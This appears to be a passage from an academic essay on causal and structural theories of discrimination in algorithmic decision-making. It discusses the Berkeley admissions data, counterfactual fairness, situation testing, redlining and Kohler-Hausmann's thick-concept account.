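If no hidden factor influences both the choice of department and the decision, the table is enough to calculate this effect. At women's admission rates in each department, the men's success rate would have been about 7 percentage points higher. But at men's rates, about 30% of the women's applications would have succeeded, almost exactly the share that did. The two results differ mostly because department A admitted women at a much higher rate than men but received few applications from women. The University of Pennsylvania page reports admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women when both sexes are given the same mix of applications.

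None of these figures suggests bias against women overall. But an average near zero is weak evidence of fairness, because bias in favour of men in one department can cancel out bias in favour of women in another. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) therefore ask whether sex had a direct effect on admission in any department.

They also take up an objection that the statistician William Kruskal made to Bickel in the 1970s. An unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might influence both the choice of department and the admission decision. Technical skill could do the same. Suppose the women who apply to an engineering department are better prepared than the men, perhaps because less confident women stay away. If the department then admits the same share of each sex, it is holding women to a higher standard, but comparing admission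 rates within departments would not reveal this discrimination.

Once they allow for hidden factors of this kind, Bhadane and colleagues can no longer calculate the direct effect, but they can check whether the data rule out a direct effect of zero. For each department, they calculate what share of all the men both applied there and got in, do the same for women, and keep the larger share. They repeat this for those who applied there and were rejected, then add the two shares they kept. If the total is above 1 for any department, sex must have had a direct effect, given their other assumptions. If not, the data fit both a fair process and an unfair one.

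In a million simulated draws based on the Berkeley data, the total never exceeded 1, and Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable". The test could not have found otherwise, because no department in the table attracted more than a third of the applicants of either sex. The largest total is therefore only about 0.32, and it would have been about 0.37 even if every department had rejected every woman. The test also does not measure how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn Bickel's conclusion, which is the useful question, since a factor of unlimited strength can explain away almost anything.

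### Counterfactual fairness

The direct effect leaves out whatever led women to apply to crowded departments. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a stricter standard that includes it. The decision has to stay the same when the person's group changes, along with everything that would have followed from belonging to the other group. Write *R* for race, *X* for the other recorded facts about a person and *Ŷ*(*r*) for the prediction the person would receive if their race were *r*. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction *y* and every other race *r′*,

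P(*Ŷ*(*r*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *R* = *r*) = P(*Ŷ*(*r′*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *R* = *r*).

Both sides describe the same person, whose actual race is *r* and whose recorded facts are *x*. The left side gives the chance of each prediction as things are, and the right side gives the chance if the person's race had been different.

The calculation has three steps, which Kusner and colleagues take from Pearl. *Abduction* uses what we know about the person to infer their background factors. *Action* replaces their race with another. *Prediction* runs the equations again with the new race and the same background factors.

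In one of their examples, a car insurer sets premiums by car colour and never looks at race. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's liking for red cars equals their aggression, plus 2 if they belong to that group. If a group member scores 5 for liking red cars, then by abduction their aggression is 3. If their race were changed, they would score 3 for liking red cars. The insurer would base this driver's premium on a score of 5 and their counterpart's on a score of 3. It can treat them equally by subtracting 2 from group members' scores, but to do so it has to know drivers' race.

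The lender with perfect foresight can fail this test. Kusner and colleagues imagine that prejudiced employers keep some qualified members of a group out of work, and that some of these people default on loans as a result. Race is then a cause of default, and a lender that correctly predicts default passes on the employers' prejudice. They propose basing decisions on things that race does not cause, such as the underlying qualifications. Any predictor that uses only such things is counterfactually fair. They think this approach also removes the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values, because the conflict arises only when the predicted outcome is associated with race.

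This standard counts more cases as discrimination than the irrationality account does, and some people will think it counts too many. Bhadane and colleagues show that in the Berkeley case it requires the university to admit men and women at equal rates overall. The university would fail the standard even if every department had judged every application impartially, because sex influenced which departments people applied to.

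### Choosing which effects count

A path-specific effect is the part of race's effect that travels along chosen causal routes, so a fairness measure based on it can count some routes and leave out others. Pearl defines it by switching routes on and off. Suppose race affects a student's educational opportunities, which affect their preparation for college and their access to test coaching, and both of these affect their test score. A researcher can isolate the route through coaching by calculating the score the student would have got with their actual preparation but the coaching typical for students of another race. An admissions committee might count that route as unfair and the route through preparation as fair.

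Nabi and Shpitser, in *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017), define discrimination as the presence of certain path-specific effects and say that which ones count depends on the field. In *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016), Zhang, Wu and Wu use path-specific effects to separate direct from indirect discrimination in lending. Race affects the loan decision directly in the first form and through features such as zip code in the second. They measure indirect discrimination by asking how approvals would change if the disadvantaged group's zip codes had the racial makeup of the advantaged group's.

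Hu's objection is about how to make the choice. In Phenomenal World, she gives the example of Jamal, a Black third-year student at the predominantly Black Pomona High School, who has a 3.7 grade average and applies for a job. To tell whether the employer treated him fairly, we have to compare him with a white counterpart, whom she calls Greg. If only the name changes, as in the résumé experiment, Greg also goes to Pomona and has a 3.7. If we correct for the average grade gap between Black and white students at Pomona, Greg has a 3.9. Or Greg might go to Diamond Ranch, the mostly white school nearby, and have a 3.82 once we correct for the national grade gap.

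Hu's example has no hiring rule, so suppose the employer calls back everyone with an average of at least 3.85. Under this rule, Jamal does not get a call.

| Jamal's counterpart | Grade average | Callback? | Did Jamal suffer discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same school, only the name changed | 3.70 | No | No |
| Same school, corrected for the school's gap | 3.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Nearby school, corrected for the national gap | 3.82 | No | No |

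The employer, the rule and Jamal's record are the same in every row, so the verdict depends entirely on who Greg is. With a cutoff of 3.8, both corrected counterparts would get a call, and Jamal would have a complaint on either comparison.

Hu argues that we cannot decide which Greg to use from causal facts alone, because the school gap, the state gap and the national gap are all equally real. We choose among them by deciding what racial equality requires. If the model then gives a result we find fair, we conclude that we chose the right paths; otherwise we change them. On her view, the conclusions rest on moral judgement, and causal reasoning adds little. She suggests starting instead with the outcomes that a racially just procedure would produce. To judge whether the tiny number of Black students admitted to Stuyvesant, an elite public high school in New York, is unfair, she thinks we need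 to decide what such schools are for and how much racial balance matters in them, which a causal diagram would not help us do.

Defenders of causal models agree that the models need moral judgements but think it useful to write those judgements down. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), one of the creators of counterfactual fairness, calls value judgements part of the input to a machine learning system. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, see a causal model as a convenient way for experts and the people affected to state and debate their assumptions about where discrimination comes from. Hu herself allows that drawing a causal diagram might improve public debate.

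This reply is stronger for some parts of the Jamal example than for others. Whether a white Jamal should count as having gone to a different school is a moral question about which routes to include. But once we decide to keep him at Pomona, the size of the correction is largely a factual matter. The national gap is weak evidence of how Pomona treats its Black students, and even the school's own gap is an average difference that may have causes other than the school. Anyone who proposes 3.9 is making a claim about Pomona that others can investigate.

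In a passage that Silva quotes, Kusner and colleagues warn that no experiment can fully test the counterfactual parts of a model, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. They recommend treating these parts as conjectures, to be revised when new evidence arrives. Making an assumption explicit lets people dispute it, but evidence may not settle the dispute.

### Situation testing with a changed counterpart

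Alvarez and Ruggieri's method for individual complaints depends on a careful choice of counterpart. It builds on situation testing, a legal technique that has been adapted for databases. When a woman complains that a bank refused her a loan, an investigator finds a group of women and a group of men whose finances resemble hers. If the bank rejected more of the women, she may have a case.

The weakness of this method is that it takes her finances as given. If women earn less because of how employers treat them, a man with the same salary is not in the same position. Alvarez and Ruggieri borrow the phrase "fairness given the difference" from Kohler-Hausmann for the idea that a fair comparison has to allow for this. They still compare the complainant with similar women, but they use a causal model to estimate what her finances would have been if she were a man, and then look for men whose finances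 are similar to that estimate. In their example, a woman who earns $35,000 has a male counterpart who earns $50,796 and has a larger bank balance.

Alvarez and Ruggieri tried their method on 5,000 simulated loan applicants. The simulated bank rejected 60.9% of women. It would have rejected 38.7% of them if they had been men, close to the 39.2% of men it did reject. With comparison groups of 15, ordinary situation testing flagged possible discrimination against 3.2% of the women, and the new method flagged 16.8%. A check for counterfactual fairness, which compares each woman only with her own counterpart, flagged 22%. When Alvarez and Ruggieri added each woman and her counterpart to the two comparison groups, their method flagged 24.5%, including every case the counterfactual fairness check had flagged.

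The extra cases include women whom the bank would still have rejected, but only narrowly, if they had been men. A single comparison misses these women, but a comparison with several similar men can show that most of those men got loans. Using groups also lets an investigator calculate how likely a difference is to have arisen by chance, which courts often want to know.

The woman who earns $35,000 is not clearly a victim. The simulated bank approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times their bank balance exceeds $225,000. Her male counterpart's total is only about $120,000, so he would have been far from approval too. Changing the comparison changes who can complain, but some disadvantaged applicants are still not victims of the bank.

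Alvarez and Ruggieri knew the true equations in this test because they had written them. Someone investigating a real bank would first have to persuade the bank, the complainant and perhaps a court to accept a model. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge this and describe the results as evidence for or against a claim rather than proof. They present the method as an answer to Kohler-Hausmann, and it meets her complaint that researchers ignore how race and sex shape people's records. But she also called the counterfactual model itself wrong, and the method still relies on that model.

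### Imaginary people who resemble real ones

Causal methods also require an assumption about what counterparts are like. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, found that nearly all the models in this literature treat a protected trait as if a randomized trial had assigned it. The models assume that the trait shares no causes with anything else and that the background factors are independent of one another. These assumptions imply what statisticians call ignorability: if the men in a dataset had been women, they would on average look just like the women already in it.

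A coin toss justifies the assumption in a drug trial, but law school applicants are not randomly assigned a sex in this way. Fawkes and colleagues point out that the assumption implies that every man who applied would still have gone to college, taken the admission test and applied if he had been born female. For the 1950s that is plainly false, since many of those men would never have reached college as women. Even if sex is close to random at birth, the people who apply to law school are a selected group, and selection can break the assumption. Fawkes and colleagues consider the assumption even less reasonable for race.

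Their most telling example is a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who gets good enough grades to apply to law school despite it is probably exceptional, and would have done extremely well without it. In the usual models, this person's non-disabled counterpart is an average applicant. A predictor can then satisfy counterfactual fairness while treating an outstanding candidate as an ordinary one. Jamal could be misjudged in the same way, because adding the average gap to his grades assumes that he faced average obstacles and responded to them in an average way.

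### Is counterfactual fairness just equal approval rates?

A counterpart with an average correction is also central to a mathematical dispute. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness, for all its causal modelling, achieves little more than demographic parity (also called statistical parity), under which predictions have the same distribution in every group. Their first proof shows that any counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if people's background factors are independent of race. Their second shows that any predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be turned into a counterfactually fair one.

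Silva accepts the first result for the simplest kind of model, in which the predictor uses only background factors that are independent of race. The result may not hold if the predictor also uses facts that are correlated with race but not caused by it, and it does not extend straightforwardly to path-specific rules. He rejects the second result.

The disagreement is easiest to see in a procedure that both papers discuss. The procedure subtracts the group's average from each person's test score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If the two groups average 70 and 60, and both have a standard deviation of 10, someone from the lower-scoring group who gets 75 receives an adjusted score of 1.5. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, the adjusted scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the procedure satisfies demographic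 parity.

The adjusted score is counterfactually fair only if this person would also have had an adjusted score of 1.5 as a member of the other group, which means a test score of 85. That is true if group membership lowers everybody's score by exactly 10 points. But if it lowers some people's scores by 20 and leaves others' unchanged, this person might have scored 75 in the other group, for an adjusted score of 0.5. Nobody sees both scores for the same person, so neither data nor experiments can show which description is right.

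Rosenblatt and Witter's second proof avoids the difficulty by letting them choose the causal model. They treat the adjusted score itself as the person's background factor, which makes the predictor fair by construction. Silva replies that calculating a number does not make it a cause of anything. He is right that the proof does not show the two standards to be equivalent, because a decision-maker who cares about counterfactual fairness wants to be fair according to a model they have reason to believe, not one built to fit the predictor.

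Rosenblatt and Witter still have a practical point, because researchers who assume that race shifts everyone's record by the same amount, as many do for convenience, will often end up enforcing demographic parity. In their experiments on law school data, two simple procedures that enforce demographic parity were fairer, more accurate and faster than three algorithms designed for counterfactual fairness. Silva objects that their versions of two of those algorithms misrepresent the originals, so the comparison is weaker evidence about counterfactual fairness than about one way of implementing it.

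### What causal rules cost

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, studied what happens when a college adopts these rules. They imagined admissions officers who all want more graduates and, to varying degrees, more students from an underrepresented group. They proved that, for almost every possible population of applicants, if an admissions policy satisfies counterfactual fairness or a path-specific rule, there is another policy that admits no more students and that every officer would prefer. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the college could have had more graduates and a more diverse class by dropping the rule.

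The proof assumes that the officers agree on how to rank applicants within each racial group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all. It also assumes that applicants' value to the college varies smoothly, without large numbers of people tied at the same level. The result applies only partly to counterfactual predictive parity, a causal rule which requires that, among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted. A policy can satisfy this rule without being worse for everyone, but not in the simulated college or in similar cases where the underrepresented group has a lower graduation rate.

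In the simulation, an even stranger consequence of counterfactual fairness was that only a lottery satisfied it. Suppose the best applicants have a 90% chance of admission and nobody has a higher one. Counterfactual fairness requires their counterparts of the other race to have a 90% chance on average. Race affects test scores unpredictably in this model, so those counterparts could have any score. Because nobody's chance exceeds 90%, their chances can average 90% only if each of them has exactly that chance. The same argument in reverse gives everyone in the first group a 90% chance too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could consider age but still not test scores.

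The lottery result no longer holds if race changes everyone's score by the same amount. If being Black at Pomona lowered every Black student's grade average by exactly 0.2, Jamal's employer could satisfy counterfactual fairness with a cutoff of 3.85 for white applicants and 3.65 for Black applicants. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. Assuming a uniform effect makes the rule workable in Jamal's case, and it also brings the rule closest to demographic parity.

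How much this counts against the counterfactual account depends on what the account is for. The rules are bad advice for a college that wants graduates and diversity, and they may harm the students they are supposed to protect. Someone who believes that each applicant has a right not to lose a place because of race could tolerate fewer graduates in order to respect that right, since the officers in the proof give it no weight. A lottery is harder to defend on those grounds, because the disadvantaged applicant wanted the college to recognize what they had achieved despite their circumstances, and a lottery ignores everyone's achievements. The problem is also not limited to causal rules, since Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups and uses no causal ideas.

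## Discrimination as part of racial stratification: the structural account

In a causal test of discrimination, we ask how one person would have fared as a member of another race. Structural theorists start with the society instead, and think we cannot say what is wrong with turning someone away for being Black until we know what being Black involves there: where Black people can live, what their schools are like, what employers assume about them and how the police treat them.

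### Societies that rank people by race

In *Rethinking Racism* (1997), the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva criticized the usual explanation of racial inequality in the social sciences. Most researchers took racism to be a set of beliefs that made individuals prejudiced, which sometimes led them to discriminate. Researchers therefore measured racism by asking about attitudes, such as whether someone would object if a relative brought a Black friend home to dinner, and they usually found that it was declining. Many of the survey questions dated from the era of legal segregation and had hardly changed since.

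Bonilla-Silva also objected to the idea that racists are irrational. He thought racial hierarchies had a partly rational basis when they began and might still have one, because the race at the top gains from them. If he is right, better reasoning would not necessarily end discrimination.

Bonilla-Silva proposed studying racialized social systems, meaning societies whose economy, politics, social life and ideas depend partly on sorting people into races. The sorting always involves a ranking, and the race at the top tends to earn more and get better jobs. These societies also rank people by class and gender. He contrasted them with societies such as Switzerland, where several ethnic groups live together without one necessarily ranking above the others. He used "racism" only for the ideology that goes with a racial system.

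People have to keep such a system going. In *Rethinking racism again* (2026), Bonilla-Silva argues that ordinary white people do most of this, through action and inaction, because they have grown used to treating white norms as normal. He adds that committed racists contribute less than most analysts suppose.

The philosopher Sally Haslanger treats hierarchy as part of what race is, rather than as an effect of race. Roughly, she holds that a group is a race if society gives its members a subordinate or privileged position, and if people treat real or imagined bodily features as signs of the members' ancestry and as marking them out for that position. If the hierarchy disappeared, people would still differ in skin colour and ancestry, but they would no longer belong to races in this sense.

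### Redlining and its later effects

Redlining is an example of how a racial structure works. From the 1930s, lenders and federal housing agencies in the United States treated Black neighbourhoods as bad risks, which made it hard for residents to get mortgages. Kassam and Marino (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* that the rule was written in terms of neighbourhoods, but the people who drew the boundaries had racist intentions. By the time Congress outlawed the practice in 1968, many white families had spent decades building wealth in their homes, while many Black families had missed the chance.

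The neighbourhoods remained, and other institutions relied on them. American children usually go to school near home, and Kohler-Hausmann writes that in most major cities, segregation and official neglect have left large differences in average quality between schools in white and Black neighbourhoods. An employer who knows this may trust a Black applicant's diploma less. The applicant may then end up in a badly paid job with irregular hours. Kassam and Marino, drawing on the writer Cathy O'Neil, describe a driver who has to commute to such a job through neighbourhoods with poor safety records. An insurer that tracks where people drive will charge this driver more. Police also patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, so a tool that predicts reoffending from zip codes will tend to rate their residents as riskier.

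Each institution uses the disadvantage that an earlier one caused as information for its own decisions. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, whom Kassam and Marino quote, observe that an unequal result in one area makes it rational to use that result in the next as a proxy (a feature that stands in for a protected trait such as race). The employer, the insurer and the developer of the risk tool may all have accurate statistics, and none of them needs to dislike Black people. On the irrationality account, it is hard to say which of them did anything wrong, but on the structural account each decision is suspect because it passes the disadvantage on.

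It is also hard to say how much of today's inequality redlining caused, because it operated alongside segregated schools, job discrimination and other barriers. This uncertainty matters for anyone who wants to repair the damage from one practice, but it matters less for the structural account, which is about how the practices support one another.

Fairness researchers usually encounter this history as a dataset column listing each person's race. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that such data make race look like a fixed personal attribute. The records behind the COMPAS dispute came from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, and one of the ProPublica journalists told them that he did not know how the county classified people. Police forces may rely on self-identification, other state records or an officer's impression,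 and a person's recorded race can change from one record to the next.

Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes have suggested replacing racial labels with race-like groups that a program finds in data on segregation. Hanna and colleagues are reluctant to do this because people sort one another by race, and groups that reflect housing patterns may be of little use for studying courts or schools. They want researchers to keep measuring race but to ask who classified people and for what purpose.

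### Discrimination as a thick concept

Kohler-Hausmann based a theory of discrimination on this account of race. She begins with the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between thin ethical concepts, such as "bad" and "right", and thick ones, such as "coward", "brutality" and "gratitude". Calling an act bad only judges it, while calling it cowardly also describes it, in a way that makes sense only to someone who knows what people expect of one another when facing danger.

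In her view, discrimination is a thick concept. If it meant only choosing badly or irrationally, antidiscrimination law would have to forbid every mean or foolish decision, and it does not. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. They agree that this may be irrational, unkind and a breach of the officer's duty to judge academic merit. But earlobes do not affect where people live or what others expect of them. An applicant rejected for her earlobes is unlikely to be treated that way elsewhere, while one rejected for her race may get the same response from employers, landlords and the police.

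Kohler-Hausmann then distinguishes two uses of "because." We can say that a glass broke because a spoon hit it, which names the event that caused the break, or because it was fragile, which describes the structure of the glass. The second explanation is constitutive, meaning that it accounts for what something can do by describing its parts and how they fit together. She thinks "because of race" calls for this kind of explanation. If a white driver says that she escaped a speeding ticket because she is white, Kohler-Hausmann takes her to mean that being white in the United States partly consists in being presumed law-abiding and deserving of leniency.

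These two ideas lead to her definition, on which an action or practice is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces an aspect of the category in a morally objectionable way. The officer who lets the white driver go acts on the presumption about white people, and every such stop helps sustain it. To call this discriminatory, we also need a view about how the police ought to treat drivers of different races.

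The definition also covers an employer who says he is dismissing a woman because she needs physical accommodations at work, not because she is pregnant. Kohler-Hausmann argues that to recognize this as pregnancy discrimination, we have to know that pregnancy involves physical changes and believe that employers owe something to people who go through them.

Her most elaborate example is an island with a privileged class called Royals, who wear purple capes, carry sticks and hold the best jobs. Other people step off the sidewalk when a Royal approaches. A visiting anthropologist could find out that they would stay on the sidewalk if the person approaching had no cape or stick. She still would not know whether they step off to debase themselves, to make room on a narrow sidewalk or because they like walking in the road. To know that, the anthropologist has to learn what Royals are on this island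 and how they live in relation to everyone else.

The example convincingly shows what the counterfactual leaves out, but it does not show that the counterfactual is useless. If the anthropologist found that people step aside for everyone, with or without a cape, she would have to look for another explanation.

### What Eddie Murphy's newspaper shows

The television sketch that Kohler-Hausmann's title refers to resembles an audit study with a single tester. After watching the soap opera *Dynasty* many times and reading greeting cards, Eddie Murphy goes out in white make-up as "Mr. White". A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper. On a bus, the white passengers start a party with music and drinks once the last Black man gets off. A bank lends him $50,000 although he has no collateral, credit or identification.

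On the counterfactual account, the free newspaper is evidence of discrimination because Murphy would have had to pay for it without the make-up. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that he would have had to pay, but does not think this makes the shopkeeper's act discriminatory. Suppose the make-up had given him freckles and the shopkeeper liked freckles. He would again have had to pay without it, yet nobody would want a law against the shopkeeper's preference. We recognize discrimination in the sketch because we know what it is to be Black or white in New York and think shopkeepers should treat Black and white customers alike.

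She explains the force of audit studies in the same way. In her view, giving Lakisha and Emily the same résumé does not create two applicants who differ only in race, because race affects what employers read into a résumé. (Whether this makes it impossible to isolate race as a cause is a separate dispute.) Even a high-school diploma is hard to match. If the researchers list a diploma without naming the school, an employer may assume that the Black applicant went to a worse one. If they name a well-known, mostly white school, the employer may make the kind of assumption about the Black applicant that people make about beneficiaries of affirmative action. Some cities have very few racially integrated schools, which might otherwise seem like a neutral choice.

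The researchers have to choose, and their choice reflects a view about what a fair employer should ignore. On this account, the résumé experiment is strong evidence of discrimination because nearly everyone agrees that people with those credentials deserve the same response whatever their race.

People do not always agree in this way. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs with the same résumé and in the same skirt, and the man gets fewer offers. The applicants are as well matched as those in experiments that vary only the names on résumés. People will still disagree about whether the employers discriminated, because they disagree about whether it is fair to expect men and women to dress differently at work.

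A dispute of this kind arose in the lawsuit over Harvard's use of race in admissions. An expert for the plaintiffs calculated that an Asian American man who was not disadvantaged and had a 25% chance of admission would have had a chance of over 36% if Harvard had treated him as white, over 75% as Hispanic and over 95% as African American. Kohler-Hausmann replied that one cannot tell from such figures, even if they are correct, whether Harvard committed a discriminatory wrong, which is a moral question. People who accept the expert's arithmetic can still disagree about whether the Supreme Court was right to rule against Harvard in 2023.

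### Judging a practice by what it does to the hierarchy

Some structural theorists focus less on what an act means than on how it affects the racial hierarchy. The legal scholar Owen Fiss defended an early version of this view in *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976), which Kohler-Hausmann cites. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees the equal protection of the laws, and courts have mostly read this guarantee as a limit on how the state may classify people. Fiss argued that it should instead stop the state from worsening or perpetuating the low position of an especially disadvantaged group. His central case was Black Americans. On his reading, a law can violate the guarantee without mentioning race, and a program that favours Black applicants does not necessarily violate it.

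Kassam and Marino propose a similar test for algorithms. They call the use of an algorithm racially discriminatory if it harms marginalized people in ways that add to racial stratification. The developers' intentions do not matter, and the use of an algorithm can be discriminatory even if the algorithm satisfies every parity measure or predicts perfectly. For example, if prejudice keeps Black employees from rising in a company, a program that correctly predicts who will rise will recommend fewer Black applicants.

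Their other main example is car insurance. Insurers traditionally hold that a premium should match the claims they expect a customer to make, and some now use credit scores to predict claims. Poorer people tend to have worse scores, and Black Americans tend to be poorer, so they tend to pay more, which makes them poorer still. Kassam and Marino think charging these premiums is wrong, even though they accurately reflect expected claims, because it deepens an existing inequality.

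For criminal justice, they draw on the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argues that wrongly jailing people does more damage to Black communities than to white ones because of the justice system's other effects there. For some crimes, he would therefore set a higher risk threshold for Black suspects. This conflicts less with the irrationality account than it seems to, because the argument for a single threshold assumed that detention has the same harms and benefits for everyone. If the threshold is 50% and damage to the community makes detention 40% more harmful for one group, that group's threshold rises to 70%.

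A purely rational planner could thus agree with Huq if the facts support him, and Huq himself says that separate thresholds might be efficient as well as fair. But it is not obvious that the facts support him. Victims of crime often live in the same neighbourhoods as suspects, so preventing a crime there may also be worth more.

Another legal scholar, Deborah Hellman, objects that Huq counts benefits to people whom the algorithm never scored. She argues that if COMPAS is unfair to some Black defendants, a benefit to other Black people does not make up for it. Kassam and Marino reply that fairness between individuals may not be the central value in opposing racism. This reply is consistent with the rest of their view, but it does not address a defendant's complaint about how the court treated him.

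Their test can also be hard to apply. For example, the lender could equalize approval rates among good borrowers by making riskier loans to group B, but these loans would help some families build wealth and ruin the credit of others. Nobody could tell from the lender's data which effect would be larger in the long run. The result also depends on what the algorithm replaces. A hiring program that favours white applicants may still narrow the racial gap if the human managers it replaces favoured them more.

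In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) argues that fairness researchers have inherited three bad habits from American discrimination law, though she does not propose a fairness test. One habit is the search for a culprit. In 1978 the legal scholar Alan Freeman criticized the Supreme Court for expecting victims to trace their treatment to particular blameworthy people, which left wider social conditions beyond the law's reach. Hoffmann thinks researchers repeat this mistake when they look for bad data or a bad algorithm to blame instead of a person.

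Researchers also tend to look at one trait at a time and only at who loses. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed that Black women lost employment cases partly because courts compared them with Black men or with white women, both of whom had an advantage that Black women lacked. Some computer scientists have responded by checking for fairness across very many combinations of traits. Hoffmann considers this an improvement but wants researchers to ask how institutions create the categories and how they benefit the people at the top.

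Hoffmann's last complaint is about a narrow focus on rights, opportunities and money. Safiya Noble, who studies search engines, found that Google returned degrading results for the query "black girls". These results did not deny anyone a job or a loan, and Hoffmann doubts that an apology, a small technical change or even compensation can make up for an attack on people's dignity.

Better measures could address some of these criticisms. Hoffmann points out that equal error rates can hide unequal harm, because richer people find it easier to contest a mistake. Suppose a system wrongly flags 5% of the people in each of two groups. If four in five of those flagged in the richer group win an appeal, but only one in five in the poorer group do, the mistake stands for 1% of the richer group and 4% of the poorer one. Researchers could detect this difference by counting errors after appeals, but it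 is less clear what they could count to measure the insult in a search result.

### What a constitutive diagram would show

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest a different kind of tool, a diagram of what makes up a social category. They introduce it with the example of Catholicism. Sunday Mass and belief in the Pope's infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, so a causal diagram with arrows from "Catholic" to each of them would wrongly treat being Catholic as something that comes first and produces them.

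A person can depart from Catholic beliefs and practices and still be a Catholic, as in the example of Clara, who rejects the Pope and has not been to Mass since she was six. But if all Catholics gave up Mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, Catholicism itself would change. A causal diagram would not show this, because only the value for Sunday worship would change, while "Catholic" would keep its present meaning.

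They make the same argument about the Berkeley case. More men than women choose maths, and people associate maths with men. On their view, these facts are part of what it currently means to be a man or a woman.

| | Causal diagram | Constitutive diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a line | One thing brings about another | One thing is part of what makes another what it is |
| Timing | The cause comes before the effect | The parts exist together |
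| Maths at Berkeley | Sex influences which department people choose | The link between men and maths is part of the social meaning of sex |
| Question | Would the decision change if sex changed and other things stayed the same? | How would the meaning of sex change if people no longer linked maths with men? |

An investigator using a constitutive diagram would see that holding the choice of department fixed may remove part of what sex discrimination is about. The diagram would also show which practices a society would have to change to make sex matter less. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think it would let people argue on the right terms about which decisions are wrong, though they do not expect the diagram itself to show which ones are.

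Such a diagram is hard to check. Two researchers who disagree about whether sex influences the choice of department can look for evidence, but more data may not help if they agree on all the patterns and disagree about whether those patterns are part of sex or effects of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave open how to decide which features are constitutive, and they do not draw a full diagram for race or sex, so their idea is still a proposal for a method that others would have to develop.

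### The missing moral theory

Kohler-Hausmann acknowledges two gaps in her definition, which she calls black boxes. The definition doesn't describe the categories that rank people in a given society or establish what is fair given those categories. Until the second, moral gap is filled, two people can accept her definition and still disagree about Harvard or about the man in the skirt. Wilfried Hinsch's charge of circularity is also relevant, because if a practice is discriminatory when it reproduces a racial hierarchy in an objectionable way, we need a separate reason to object to it.

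Her best reply is that the rival accounts have a similar gap. Someone has to decide which aims are legitimate before applying the irrationality account, and which effects of race count before applying the counterfactual account. This reply works against anyone who presents those accounts as morally neutral, but it does not help a judge or a software developer decide what to do.

The structural theorists give some indication of the values they would fill the gap with. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann write of people who want to live in a society of democratic equals, and Kassam and Marino treat racial stratification itself as the evil to reduce. These ideals may conflict in practice. For instance, a separate risk threshold for Black suspects might reduce stratification, but some citizens might see it as a denial of equal standing.

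### Does the account find too much discrimination?

If housing, schools, jobs and policing all help rank people by race, almost any ordinary decision may support the ranking a little. Suppose a city raises its bus fares, and Black residents are poorer and take the bus more often. If we extend Kassam and Marino's test from algorithms to other decisions, the new fare counts as racial discrimination. Some people will accept this result, but a test that looks only at effects has trouble distinguishing discrimination from unjust distribution in general. Kohler-Hausmann criticized those who reject constructivism for being unable to make the same distinction.

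Her own definition is narrower in one respect, because the act has to draw on or reproduce something that makes the category what it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also deny that every practice that acts on sex is wrongful. Acting on race is not always wrongful either. For example, a hospital that recruits Black volunteers for a study of how racism affects health wrongs no one. The missing moral theory has to distinguish this hospital from an employer who rejects Black applicants. Until someone supplies that theory, we cannot tell how much would count as discrimination under her account.

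### Who is responsible?

Bonilla-Silva argues that racial hierarchy persists through the habits of millions of ordinary people. If so, no single person keeps it in place, and it may seem unfair to blame one employer for it. Kassam and Marino see an advantage in turning from individual blame to collective responsibility, which focuses mainly on what companies, governments and other bodies should do to improve matters. They add that managers have moral duties as well as duties to shareholders, so a firm cannot excuse a harmful algorithm just by pointing to its profits.

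This kind of responsibility suits a regulator better than a rejected applicant, who wants someone to answer for the decision, though sometimes an organization can do that. Kohler-Hausmann notes that in *Floyd v. City of New York*, a lawsuit about police stops, some of the plaintiffs' strongest evidence was about how the department allocated its officers and how it used the number of stops to judge both officers and precinct commanders. The plaintiffs did not try to prove that individual officers' prejudices caused hundreds of thousands of stops. A federal judge ruled against the city in 2013.

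Under the structural account, we can therefore hold someone responsible when an organization has rules and incentives that it could change. The account is less useful when the harm comes from many unconnected choices, such as where families decide to live.

### Wrongs to members of dominant groups

An employer who rejects a white applicant for being white also seems to discriminate. Kassam and Marino's definition excludes this case, because they reserve the term "algorithmic racial discrimination" for harm to people whom racism marginalizes. US employment law, by contrast, protects everyone, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court held unanimously that majority-group plaintiffs do not have to meet a higher standard of evidence than others.

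Structural theorists can still say that the employer wronged the white applicant by failing to judge them on relevant grounds, as the admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes does. But many people will think the white applicant's complaint is more like a Black applicant's complaint than like one about earlobes.

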